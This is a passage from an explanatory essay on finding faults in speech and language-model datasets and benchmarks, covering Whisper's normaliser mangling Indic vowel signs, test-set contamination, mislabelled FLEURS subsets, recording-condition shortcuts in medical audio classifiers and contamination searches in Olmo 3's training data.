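If ⊕ stands for the flipping, one round is *L*′ = *R* and *R*′ = *L* ⊕ *F*(*R*, *k*). Anyone who knows the key can undo it, because *L* = *R*′ ⊕ *F*(*L*′, *k*). Two places therefore can't lead to the same item, however thoroughly *F* scrambles its input.

For example, 6 is 01|10 in binary and 7 is 01|11. If *F* turns 10 into 11 and 11 into 00, one round sends 6 to 10|10, which is 10 in decimal, and 7 to 11|01, which is 13. After several rounds, neighbouring numbers usually end up far apart. Like the old formula, this method needs no stored list.

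In the second cooldown, the jump in training loss did not recur, and the loss improved on all the test text. This fits the diagnosis well, but the maths data had also changed. Anyone could check the diagnosis more directly by using the data and the shuffling code to list the documents the model received around step 190,000 and see whether they were unusually alike. Marin does not report having done this.

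Finding the shuffle required the training logs and the pipeline code. No test of the finished model would have pointed to it, because the evidence was in the training curve.

Marin's own team, not an outside auditor, found both faults while working in public. Outsiders did comment on an earlier problem, when the training loss kept jumping and then recovering. Some told the team that the run was doomed, and others thought the curves looked acceptable. Luca Soldaini suggested skipping unusually large corrections, as OLMo's training code does. Alec Radford, the first author of the Whisper paper, also gave advice. The suggestions did not stop the jumps. Marin stopped them by adopting a design change that the OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already recommended in published reports, and that Marin had at first decided to do without.

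### A space at the end of a text

A smaller format mismatch appeared in the training of Marin's earlier model, which has 8 billion weights. The team used a benchmark called Paloma to track how well the model predicted text from many sources. After 200,000 training steps, the team lengthened the periods in which it made smaller adjustments to the weights. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell on text that resembled the training data but rose on several other collections, including posts from Reddit and 4chan and a set of tweets for studying African American English.

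Some of Paloma's collections had a space at the end of every text, but Marin's training texts did not. As the model learned more firmly that texts do not end with a space, its score on those collections got worse. An auditor who saw only the scores could easily have reported that the model was getting worse at modeling African American English.

Again, the developer found the cause. Anyone with the weights could have measured the loss on each character and traced the problem to the last one, but they would have needed the training data to explain it. Marin does not mention removing the spaces from the benchmark.

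### Whisper's normaliser and Indic vowels

Outsiders found the fault in Whisper's normaliser. Radford and colleagues wrote a detailed normaliser for English and a short one for all other languages, because they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write one for each. The short one deletes anything in brackets, replaces every mark, symbol and punctuation character with a space, changes capitals to lower case, and merges repeated spaces. They warned that it would sometimes have unintended effects, and they published the code partly so that others could improve it.

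The normaliser replaces Hindi vowel signs with spaces because Unicode counts them as marks. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also sorts characters into categories such as letters, marks and punctuation. In the Devanagari script used for Hindi, a consonant letter includes a short "a", and writers attach a sign to it for any other vowel. The word है ("is"), for example, is the letter ह with a vowel sign on top.

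Finnish does not have this problem, although it uses letters such as ä. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) explains that the code first combines a letter and its accent into one character, which Unicode classifies as a letter. Hindi's vowel signs are not combined with the letters they attach to and remain separate characters.

In their example, the normaliser turns यह एक उदाहरण है ("This is an example") into यह एक उद हरण ह. The third word loses a vowel and splits in two, so the four-word reference becomes five words. The last word also loses its vowel.

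This can change the WER in either direction. Suppose that a recogniser makes a single mistake in this sentence.

| Recogniser's output | Mistake | WER before normalising | WER after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| यह एक उदाहरण हूँ | "am" for "is" | 1 of 4 = 25% | 0 of 5 = 0% |
| यह एक उदाहरन है | Wrong consonant in "example" | 1 of 4 = 25% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| यह एक उदहरण है | Missing vowel in "example" | 1 of 4 = 25% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

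"Am" and "is" differ only in their vowel signs, so confusing them no longer counts as an error once the normaliser has removed those signs. The wrong consonant still counts, but out of a larger number of "words". The missing vowel raises the WER because the recogniser's word no longer splits where the reference does.

In practice the normaliser usually makes the recogniser look better. The 2022 blog post *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages* describes a test in which a Malayalam sentence was put through the published code. It should have lost only its punctuation, but it came back as a string of broken consonants. A comment in the code describes the function as "keeping diacritics", but it removes them from Malayalam. The blogger then rescored Whisper's medium-sized model in 18 languages with a normaliser that keeps the vowel signs, and the WER rose in 17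 of them.

| Language | WER reported by OpenAI | WER with vowel signs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| Tamil | 23.1% | 54.9% |
| Urdu | 28.2% | 41.8% |
| Nepali | 54.4% | 114.4% |
| Sindhi | 147.0% | 129.6% |

The author could not explain why Sindhi went the other way. Mistakes like the missing vowel in the table above are one possibility.

Manohar and colleagues scored Whisper's small model with and without the normaliser, and included English and Finnish for comparison. The normaliser lowered the WER by 5.1 points in English and 3.2 in Finnish, but by 21.9 in Hindi, 41.5 in Tamil and 152.2 in Malayalam. The vowel rule doesn't explain all of this, because the scores without the normaliser also count differences in punctuation. Judging by the English and Finnish results, punctuation and capitals might account for about three to five points.

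Comparing two normalisers on the same output avoids this problem. *Breaking language barriers* (Suryan, 2025) did this for a version of Whisper with extra training on Hindi. The model's WER was 10.11% with Whisper's normaliser and 17.35% with one designed for Indic scripts. The model was fairly good at Hindi by either measure, but it made about 70% more errors than the lower figure implied.

Manohar and colleagues found that Meta also used the rule to evaluate its MMS and Seamless speech models, as did the company AssemblyAI for one of its recognisers. If every developer makes the same mistake, the ranking of their models may still be roughly right, but a Tamil speaker who chose Whisper because of a 23% error rate would have been badly misled.

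This case strongly supports publishing scoring code but gives no reason to publish training data. Whisper's Hindi output includes the vowel signs, so prompting the model would not have revealed a problem. Someone who measured the WER independently would have got a much worse result than OpenAI's and might have blamed their own recordings. The published code let them find the reason, though the description in the paper's appendix was enough for anyone who knew how Unicode treats vowel signs. To measure the effect on the WER, they also needed the weights and a public test set.

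The case also supports the argument for a variety of reviewers. Anyone who reads Malayalam can see at a glance that the normalised text is nonsense, but the OpenAI team had said it lacked this kind of knowledge. Deepgram, which sells a competing speech recogniser, reported the same fault and pointed out that the affected languages have over a billion speakers. Deepgram had a commercial reason to report the fault, but anyone can confirm it by running the code.

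The problem has been only partly fixed. *whisper normalizer*, a third-party Python package, warns users about it and adds a normaliser for Indic languages. However, the old rule is still in *basic.py* in Debian's package of whisper.cpp 1.8.3, a program for running Whisper. It is also in a copy of the scoring code for Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers. The rule does no harm in either place unless someone uses it to score an affected language, but people who copy the code may not know that.

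### How far normalisation moves a score

Even a normaliser without bugs has a large effect on scores. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven speech recognisers, mostly on English and German lectures, and scored the same transcripts in several ways.

| Treatment before scoring | Average WER |
|---|---|
| None | 21.83% |
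| Change to lower case | 18.15% |
| Remove punctuation | 15.48% |
| Both | 11.29% |
| Whisper's normaliser, with additions for German | 10.16% |

More than half of the errors in the first row were differences in formatting. The two simplest steps removed most of them, and the more elaborate replacements lowered the WER by only about another point. But a normalised WER doesn't measure capitalisation or punctuation, which matter to some users. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the US communications regulator requires both to be correct in captions because deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rely on them to follow the text.

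Radford and colleagues tested whether their English normaliser favoured Whisper by comparing it with one from FairSpeech, an academic study of racial bias in speech recognition. On most datasets the choice made little difference. On three, theirs lowered Whisper's WER significantly more, because it ignored the difference between "you're" and "you are" or between "sixty-eight million dollars" and "$68 million". They called the FairSpeech normaliser independently developed. But Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), one of whom led the FairSpeech study, write in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that OpenAI based its normaliser on that study's cleaning steps. The comparison may therefore have been less independent than it looked.

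The choice of normaliser can also change which recogniser scores better. Mei and colleagues ran a black-box audit of six services on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Speakers with aphasia often repeat words or stop mid-word. With minimal cleaning of the transcripts, Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's service. The order reversed, again with a significant difference, when the researchers removed filler words, fragments and repetitions. Average WERs changed by no more than two points, so the choice matters mainly when systems have similar scores. The transcripts date from October 2023.

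Neither ranking is wrong. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which transcript they preferred, and all six chose the most thoroughly cleaned one, but a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might want every repetition kept. The auditors needed no training data for this, but they must publish how they cleaned the text so that readers can interpret their result.

### Swiss German and the conventions of a test set

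Sometimes the reference transcript follows a convention that a correct answer need not follow. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so recognisers usually have to translate it into Standard German as they transcribe. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) trained Whisper further on Swiss recordings, mostly broadcasts with professional subtitles. On a public test set of 5,750 clips, training on 785 hours of recordings reduced the WER from 28.56% to 25.60%. Training on all 1,367 hours brought no further improvement.

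Akeret wrote a program to separate real mistakes from acceptable differences, such as when the reference has "machte" and the recogniser writes "hat gemacht", which both mean "did". Spelling can also differ. The Swiss write "grosse" where Germans write "große", so the scoring can penalise a recogniser for spelling a word as its users do. (Norwegian, with its two written standards, has a similar problem.) By the program's count, 13.8 of the 25.6 points were errors of content, and nearly all the rest came from acceptable wording. Akeret found that the program had been too strict and gives a corrected estimate of 8.5%, but the correction is based on a manual check of only 60 clips, so 13.8 is the safer figure.

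Other developers had published much lower error rates for Swiss German, between 12.1% and 17.5%. Akeret argues that contamination and shared conventions explain the difference. The best evidence is that the public description of the 17.5% system lists this same test set among the data used for training and evaluation.

To measure how much training on the test set could help, Akeret trained the original Whisper on that set alone and tested it on 200 of the same clips. The WER fell from 25.68% to 13.88% with no other extra training in Swiss German. Phi-4-multimodal, a language model that accepts audio, reached 3.9% after similar training. Whisper models already trained on Swiss German gained less, and the WER of Akeret's strongest model fell only to 20.91%.

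The experiment shows that training on the test set can produce scores as good as the published ones. It does not show that the 17.5% system got its score that way, because the system's description does not clearly separate the training data from the test data. Akeret also counts two other systems as contaminated, which uses the term loosely. Their developers tested them on separate material, although it came from the same collection or research group as some of the training data. Those models would have picked up the preferred tenses and phrasing, but not the answers. Their test sets were also different, so their scores are not directly comparable with 25.60%.

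Akeret is promoting a competing model, and at one point exaggerates the contrast by reporting the gain from honest training as 0.08 points. That figure compares a score on 200 clips with a score on all 5,750. On the full test, the gain was about three points.

Here an outsider raised the suspicion using only a public description of the training data. Settling it would require the exact list of training clips. Akeret reports no correction to the published score.

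### Text that nobody spoke

Transcripts often contain words that are not in the audio, and a recogniser can learn to write them. During Whisper's development, Radford and colleagues noticed that it tended to add speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts included the speaker's name, which a recogniser can rarely work out from 30 seconds of sound. The researchers trained the model a little longer on transcripts without names, and it stopped adding them.

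OpenAI's staff found that fault and had the data to explain it. An outsider might have guessed the cause from the output, and in a related case outsiders did. Akeret cites an earlier finding by Timmel and colleagues that Whisper reliably wrote "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("Subtitles by SWISS TXT") over the title music of Swiss television programmes. The phrase is a credit in subtitle files that nobody says aloud, so Whisper had almost certainly trained on some of those files. The claim that outputs cannot reveal the cause of a fault therefore has an exception when a phrase is odd enough to have only one likely source.

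Akeret had similar trouble with the new training data. After training on 14 series from the streaming service PlaySuisse, the model's WER rose from 26.01% to 28.93%. The subtitles turned out to include credits and descriptions of sounds mixed in with the dialogue. At another point in training, training on 125 films from the same service, which had cleaner subtitles, lowered the WER from 27.60% to 25.32%. Akeret blames the stray text for the difference. That is plausible, but the films also contained more dialect, and each score comes from only 200 clips.

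### What case reports leave out

These reports all describe searches that found something, so they don't show how often searches succeed. A person who spends a week searching a dataset and finds nothing has little reason to write about it, and a journal has little reason to publish it. Five published faults could come from ten searches, which would make a week of reading open data very productive, or from ten thousand, which would make it almost always a waste of time.

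There is no comparison group either. Staff at closed companies also find faults in their data but rarely publish them. Working in private, Marin's team would have had the same files and training curves and might well have found the same two faults. Other people know about these faults and can check the explanation because the team published its work.

The reports are also biased towards faults with dramatic symptoms, because people look for the cause of a score that is 22 points too low but mistake a two-point gain from contamination for progress. Even a visible symptom may go unexplained. In an earlier cooldown of its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin saw a large rise in the loss on one collection of web text. The team suspected another formatting difference but did not investigate.

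To learn how common these faults are, someone has to choose the datasets before knowing whether anything is wrong with them, check them all the same way, and report the clean ones too.

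## Inspections of public speech datasets

In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the quality of three speech datasets, which they chose because developers use them widely. They applied the same measurements to all three and reported where they found no problems.

- Common Voice 17 is a version of Mozilla's volunteer collection that covers 124 languages and regional varieties. The volunteers also supply the sentences and vote on each other's recordings.
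- FLEURS is a benchmark that Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) built at Google and describe in *FLEURS*. It starts from 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia, which translators put into 101 other languages. Up to three native speakers read each sentence.
- VoxPopuli consists of speeches in the European Parliament, with transcripts in 16 languages.

Software measured each clip's length, word count, background noise and proportion of speech. Native speakers of about 40 languages then reviewed 100 randomly chosen sentences from each subset. They checked whether the text made sense, matched the recording, and was in the right language and dialect. A sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 3% of the sentences, so the reviewers were likely to catch common faults but not rare ones. Most languages in Common Voice had no human reviewer.

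### Faults that software can measure

In 35 Common Voice languages, the median clip lasts less than four seconds, because volunteers can contribute sentences of any length, including single words. The medians in VoxPopuli range from roughly 6 to 13 seconds. A recogniser trained only on very short clips may fail on long recordings, such as a film that needs subtitles.

Short clips also contain a lot of silence, since the volunteer has to press a button, speak, and press it again. In four Common Voice languages, less than half of the audio is speech. Taiwanese Southern Min, one of the four, has 21 hours of audio, of which 48.3%, or about ten hours, is speech. The appendix lists only 5.73 hours of audio that volunteers had approved. If the same proportion holds there, the approved clips contain less than three hours of speech.

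The Danish part of FLEURS is also less than half speech, in this case because many speakers sat too far from the microphone. Users had complained about faulty FLEURS recordings on Hugging Face in April 2023, two years before the audit.

Counting speakers is just as easy. Nineteen people recorded all 22.9 hours of Macedonian in Common Voice, so a recogniser trained on this data could learn their voices rather than the language. Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole have one speaker each, although those three subsets total only about five minutes.

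Software could also have caught some of the odd sentences that the reviewers noticed. The Catalan subset has long runs of sentences, apparently generated from a template, in which "No he anat mai a" ("I have never been to") is followed by one place name after another.

Anyone with the files can repeat these measurements. A black-box audit of a recogniser trained on the data might show that it performs poorly on long recordings or unfamiliar voices, but the auditor would have to guess why.

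### Faults that take a speaker of the language

Most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese, but for formal writing they use standard written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin. The two differ in vocabulary and grammar. For example, "he is not" is 佢唔係 in written Cantonese and 他不是 in standard Chinese, with no characters in common. Arabic has a similar division between Modern Standard Arabic, which people use in education and religion, and the regional dialects they speak at home.

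Lau and colleagues sorted the sentences in several subsets with programs that look for words typical of each variety.

| Subset, by its label | Formal standard | Everyday variety | Mixed | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, Cantonese | 89.8% | 0% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Common Voice, Cantonese | 0.1% | 75.7% | 0.2% | 24.1% |
| Common Voice, Hong Kong Chinese | 9.6% | 40.3% | 0.3% | 49.8% |
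| FLEURS, Egyptian Arabic | 98.6% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Common Voice, Arabic | 76.3% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 20.3% |

Researchers who inspected the FLEURS subset labelled Cantonese found no Cantonese sentences in it. The label probably comes from a footnote in the FLEURS paper by Conneau and colleagues. The sentences came from an older translation benchmark, where they were labelled "Chinese (Trad)", meaning Chinese in traditional characters. Conneau and colleagues renamed them "Cantonese Chinese" for clarity.

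Their quality control was unlikely to catch this, because workers checked whether each recording matched its sentence. People in Hong Kong routinely read standard Chinese aloud with Cantonese pronunciation, so the recordings did match and workers had no reason to reject them.

Because of the mislabelling, a recogniser that turns spoken Cantonese into standard Chinese does well on this test, while one that writes down the words people use in conversation would lose points. If the training data is mislabelled in the same way, the error rate won't show the problem, and a user who wants a faithful Cantonese transcript will get something closer to a translation.

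Outsiders knew about this before the audit. *HK-LegiCoST* (2023), which presents another Cantonese speech dataset, described the FLEURS subset as Cantonese speech with standard Chinese transcripts, and someone had filed a public report with the maintainers of the translation benchmark. *FLEURS-R* (2024), a version with cleaner audio, nevertheless kept the label, and *FireRedAudio* (2026) still lists a Cantonese score among its results for the 102 FLEURS languages.

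Language tags usually pair a language with a country, but Modern Standard Arabic doesn't belong to one. Lau and colleagues suspect that the creators of FLEURS labelled its Arabic as Egyptian because the format required a country. A developer who trusted the label would think they had tested a recogniser on the Arabic spoken in Cairo, when they had tested it on encyclopedia sentences in Modern Standard Arabic.

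The division between software and speakers is not strict. Software produced all the percentages in the table, but somebody who knew the languages first had to suspect the problem and write the rules. A computer could then apply the rules to every sentence, which would be too tedious for volunteers.

Sometimes even a speaker of the language can't explain what is in the files. In the Southern Min subset, nearly every entry is a word or short phrase written first in Chinese characters and then in the Latin alphabet, as in 竹東(Tik-tang). The volunteer says it once, but the transcript contains it twice. When Lau and colleagues asked the contributors about this, they explained that most speakers of Southern Min are not used to reading it, and that those who can read it disagree about which script to use. They included both scripts so that more people could take part, which was sensible for recruiting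 readers but produced bad transcripts.

VoxPopuli had no faults of this kind. Lau and colleagues see this as evidence that such faults are concentrated in languages without an official written standard. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in collection method. VoxPopuli's transcripts record what speakers said in parliament, whereas speakers for the other two datasets read sentences from a screen. The comparison can't separate the effects of language and method.

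### The Norwegian test

Norwegian's two written standards are called Bokmål and Nynorsk. The paper gives an example, a line about covering oneself with song and harp-playing:

- Nynorsk: Har eg dekt meg med song og harpespel
- Bokmål: Har jeg dekket meg med sang og harpespill

Four of the eight words differ, so a recogniser that hears everything correctly but writes the other standard has a WER of 50%. (The paper prints these two sentences with their labels apparently swapped. Its own text gives "jeg" as the Bokmål for "I" and "eg" as the Nynorsk. The slip doesn't affect the results.)

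FLEURS labels its Norwegian as Bokmål and Common Voice labels its Norwegian as Nynorsk, but the auditors found that 8.8% of the FLEURS sentences are Nynorsk and 8.1% of the Common Voice sentences are Bokmål. About another tenth of the sentences in each dataset mix the two.

To see how much this matters, Lau and colleagues took a recogniser trained on Bokmål and tested it on both datasets.

| Type of error | FLEURS (mostly Bokmål) | Common Voice (mostly Nynorsk) | Difference |
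|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | 10.0% | 35.0% | +25.0 |
| Deleted words | 11.1% | 11.8% | +0.7 |
| Inserted words | 2.2% | 1.6% | −0.6 |
| Total WER, as reported | 23.8% | 49.1% | +25.3 |

The parts add up to slightly less than the totals, and the paper does not explain why. The gap is too small to matter here.

Nearly all of the increase is in substitutions, as expected from a difference in spelling. Poor audio would probably have made the recogniser miss more words as well. The auditors also read the substitutions and found that most were the Bokmål forms of the right words, though they give no count.

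Still, changing the dataset changed the speakers, microphones and subjects as well as the spelling. People who write Nynorsk may also speak dialects further from those the recogniser learned, and unfamiliar pronunciation causes substitutions too. The Common Voice subset has only 1.67 hours of audio from 38 people, and the test used only part of it. We therefore can't attribute exactly 25 points of error to spelling.

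A cleaner test would keep the recordings and the recogniser's output the same, rewrite the Nynorsk references in Bokmål, and rescore the output. The comparison of two normalisers on Whisper's Hindi output worked this way. The Norwegian test would need only the test recordings and someone who writes both standards, not the recogniser's training data.

A Norwegian reader could tell from the output alone that the recogniser writes Bokmål, but the published transcripts show that the test is scored against a different form of written Norwegian. Common Voice has not resolved the problem, and Lau and colleagues criticise a decision in its community to merge Bokmål and Nynorsk.

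### How independent was the audit?

FLEURS is not a clear example of outsiders finding faults that a developer had missed, because all six auditors work for Google, as did the whole FLEURS team when it built the benchmark. The auditors were outsiders to Common Voice and VoxPopuli. They don't seem to have been lenient with FLEURS, since the Cantonese, Arabic and Danish findings are among the most embarrassing in the paper.

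The audit shows that outsiders could have found the faults in the data, since apart from the Norwegian recogniser it relied on files that anyone can download. It would be harder to assemble a similar group of volunteers, who together speak 40 languages.

A smaller inspection can still catch gross faults. Samir, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Approach for Auditing Multilingual Phonetic Transcript Archives*, checked X-IPAPACK, a large collection of recordings with phonetic transcripts, which spell out sounds rather than words. They annotated only 20 samples per language and found systematic errors in ten languages. Leaving those languages out of the training data improved a recogniser. Twenty samples give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects about 14% of a language's transcripts, so this method works for languages whose transcripts are mostly wrong but can miss those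 with only a few errors.

### Shared recordings in deepfake datasets

Some faults show up only when datasets are compared. A deepfake-speech detector is meant to tell real voices from synthetic ones, and developers often train it on one dataset and test it on another to show that it works on unfamiliar material. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 deepfake-speech datasets and found that many take their real speech from the same few collections, especially LJSpeech, VCTK, AISHELL and collections derived from LibriVox audiobooks.

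Suppose two datasets both use VCTK for their real voices and add synthetic voices from different programs. A detector trained on the first may learn to recognize the sound of VCTK's microphones and rooms and label everything else fake. It would also do well on the second dataset by relying on those recording conditions, but it would label a genuine phone call fake.

A table of basic facts sometimes shows the overlap. Four of the 39 datasets each have 107 reported speakers, 46 men and 61 women.

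Staněk and colleagues conclude that the shared sources discredit tests across datasets, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that such tests may overstate how well detectors work. They worked from papers and project pages, and did not train a detector to see how much its score depends on the overlap. They also couldn't say how many recordings any two datasets share, because most developers don't publish which speakers or clips they used. Measuring the effect would require testing the same detector on real speech from a shared source and from a new one.

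A black-box audit with fresh recordings could show that a detector performs worse than advertised. Auditors can use the published sources to find a likely reason and to identify which recordings would be fresh. Staněk and colleagues have put their map of sources online so that others can check it before choosing a test set. Only 19 of the 39 datasets give both the number of speakers and their gender, so it is hard to test on the other 20 whether a detector wrongly flags women more often than men.

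### Medical classifiers that recognise the recording

Some of the clearest confirmed cases of models learning the recording conditions are medical. In 2021, a speech-research competition asked teams to detect COVID-19 from a person's cough or voice. *A Summary of the ComParE COVID-19 Challenges* (Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2022) reports that every recording sampled fewer than 12,000 times per second came from an infected person. There were 30 such recordings in the cough task and 37 in the speech task.

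Every muffled recording in the dataset came from someone with COVID-19, an unintended result of how the data was collected. The first version of the survey had an unclear answer option that could mean either "tested negative" or "not tested", so the organisers left out all negative cases from that period. That version also accepted muffled and other low-quality recordings, which a later version rejected.

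Most teams' models labelled every muffled recording in the test set as infected. When the organisers removed those recordings, their own cough system's score fell from 73.8% to 68.6%, and their speech system's from 72.1% to 70.9%. These scores average the accuracy on infected and uninfected people, so guessing gives 50%. The test sets were small, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but the pattern in the models' answers is hard to explain unless they treated muffling as a sign of infection.

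This case fits the many-eyes principle poorly. Nineteen teams submitted results, and all of them had the audio files and the training labels. The organisers do not credit any team with spotting the problem, and say they regret not finding it earlier. Information about when or how people made the recordings would have made the problem easier to see, but the organisers had not given it to the teams. They have since pointed researchers to a larger release that includes these details.

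*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The paper examines the Pitt corpus, the most widely used English dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, which contains recordings of patients and healthy people describing the same picture. Liu and colleagues cut out all the speech, joined the silent parts together, and trained a classifier on those.

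| Recordings | Accuracy on whole recordings | Accuracy on silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS, a cleaned selection from Pitt | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| A separate Mandarin dataset | 81.0% | 57.3% |

The classifier was slightly more accurate when nobody was talking. On the Mandarin recordings, its accuracy on silence was close to chance, which suggests that silence itself doesn't reveal the disease, for example through breathing. A classifier trained on the participants' voices and tested only on the interviewer's still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time. Background noise or something else about the recording conditions must have differed between patients and healthy people, but nobody has established what.

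Finding the fault required the recordings, the diagnoses and the times at which people spoke. Researchers need approval and a password to use the corpus, but this restricted access was enough for outsiders to find the fault. This supports the argument that access can sometimes serve the same purpose as publication. Finding the fault also took a long time, and by then 543 papers had cited the corpus and one had reported 94.2% accuracy on the original recordings.

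Removing the noise from recordings may make classifiers generalize worse. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the original recordings and on several cleaned versions, then tested them on a separate English dataset. The classifiers trained on the original recordings generally did best. A model can apparently learn something about the disease as well as the shortcut, and cleaning may damage both. The separate dataset has only 56 recordings, so a few people could change the ranking. Sun and colleagues also point out that the makers of the cleaned versions never released their cleaning methods. Nobody can process a new patient's recording in the same way, which is a good reason to publish the pipeline as well as the data.

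The problem may be more widespread. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports similar tests on five other clinical datasets, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, one method scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on whole recordings. For depression, it scored 0.74 on both. But on one Parkinson's dataset, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.46 without speech, as expected if the method relies on the voice.

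These results are much weaker than the one for Alzheimer's. The dysarthria dataset has 15 speakers, so the test set had about three. In the depression dataset, a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so a score of 0.74, with or without speech, is less impressive. Jouaiti and Ma say that they have not identified the cues or shown that all of the performance comes from them.

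Some shortcuts can't be found by listening to the silent parts of recordings. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in the United Kingdom who had taken a laboratory test. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.846, which is the probability that it ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one (0.5 is guessing). When they compared infected and uninfected people of the same age and gender with the same symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619.

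Most people in the national testing programme had taken a test because they felt ill, so symptoms and infection were more closely linked in this group than in the general population. The classifier was largely detecting symptoms, which people can report without being recorded. The recordings themselves were not at fault, and an auditor could have listened to every clip without discovering the problem. Finding it required the questionnaire answers that went with the recordings. The researchers have made their dataset and code public.

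### From a faulty dataset to a faulty model

Finding a fault in a dataset does not show that any particular product has it, because the developer may never have used the data. Lau and colleagues blame the mislabelled FLEURS subset for a recent version of Whisper switching unpredictably between Cantonese and standard Chinese, but they can't know whether Whisper's secret training data included FLEURS. Even if it did, FLEURS has only about 12 hours per language, a tiny amount by Whisper's standards. Subtitles from the web are a likelier source, because Hong Kong broadcasters also tend to subtitle Cantonese speech in standard Chinese, but this is also a guess.

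Even if a developer used the data, the fault may have done no harm. Software can trim the silence from the Danish clips before training, and some three-second clips will probably do little harm to a model that has also trained on thousands of hours of long recordings. Lau and colleagues say that silence is generally a bigger problem for systems that generate speech than for those that recognise it.

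Liu and colleagues got further than most because they trained models as well as inspecting the data. They showed that a classifier trained on the original Pitt recordings can learn to predict a diagnosis from audio that contains no speech. They did not show that any clinic uses such a classifier. An auditor with access to a clinic's system could test it for this fault by running it on the silent parts of that clinic's own recordings, without needing to see its training data.

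## Searches of a language model's training data

Random samples can reveal common faults in training text, but they are almost useless for finding a single document. Olmo 3, a fully open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, was first trained on about six trillion tokens. Checking whether they include a particular test question requires a computer search, and the result depends heavily on how the search compares texts.

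### Exact, overlapping and similar text

The strictest method is exact-match search. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so the software first builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the data sorted by the text that follows it. For "the cat sat on the mat", the list looks like this:

| Text from this position on | Position |
|---|---|
| cat sat on the mat | 2 |
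| mat | 6 |
| on the mat | 4 |
| sat on the mat | 3 |
| the cat sat on the mat | 1 |
| the mat | 5 |

The list is sorted, so all occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other. The software finds them by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the phrase. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps. But changing a single word in the middle of a copied question breaks the match.

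Overlap search can find a test question even if the copy in the training data differs slightly. The software cuts each question into short runs of consecutive tokens, known as n-grams, and looks for the same runs in the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical filter. When the filter finds a run of eight tokens shared by a question and a training document, it extends the match one token at a time, then scores how much of the question, the answer and any accompanying passage the document contains. The developers remove documents that score 0.85 or more. They acknowledge that the filter won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

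It takes surprisingly little paraphrasing to escape. Compare these two instructions:

- Write a function to find the volume of a sphere
- Write a program to compute the volume of a ball

Only three of the ten words differ, but the sentences have no run of five words in common.

Embedding search tries to compare meanings. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and texts about the same thing tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

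cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |*a*| is the square root of *a* · *a*. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

Searching by embeddings can find paraphrases and translations, but it also returns many texts that only share a topic, so a person or another model has to judge the matches. It needs far more computing than searching by overlap. *IronLLM* (2026) searched its pretraining text by overlap and used embeddings only for the instructions from a later round of training.

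### Test questions in Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran an embedding search on a much larger scale. They work outside the Allen Institute, and published their results in February 2026 and a revised version in November. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later rounds of training, which teach it to follow instructions and to reason, and a 1% sample of the text from the earlier rounds. They looked for questions from four benchmarks:

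- MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners
- CodeForces, 468 problems from programming competitions
- MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each
- ZebraLogic, 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out, for example, who lives in which house

The search for programming problems went as follows:

1. Compute embeddings for about 260 GB of text, which took two days on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia processor.
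2. For each test question, find the 100 most similar training texts.
3. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether the training text contains an equivalent task.
4. Use about 13,000 of its judgements per benchmark to train two smaller models, which judge the remaining pairs.
5. Check 190 pairs by hand and compare the results with Gemini's.

A search for exact copies was enough to find ZebraLogic puzzles in the data from Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning round, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. The data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and of about 70% of those with a grid of four by four or larger.

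Any overlap search of that data would have caught word-for-word copies, and Olmo's developers have a tool for it. The puzzles were in a later round of training, but according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers concentrated their searches on the middle of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of pretraining.

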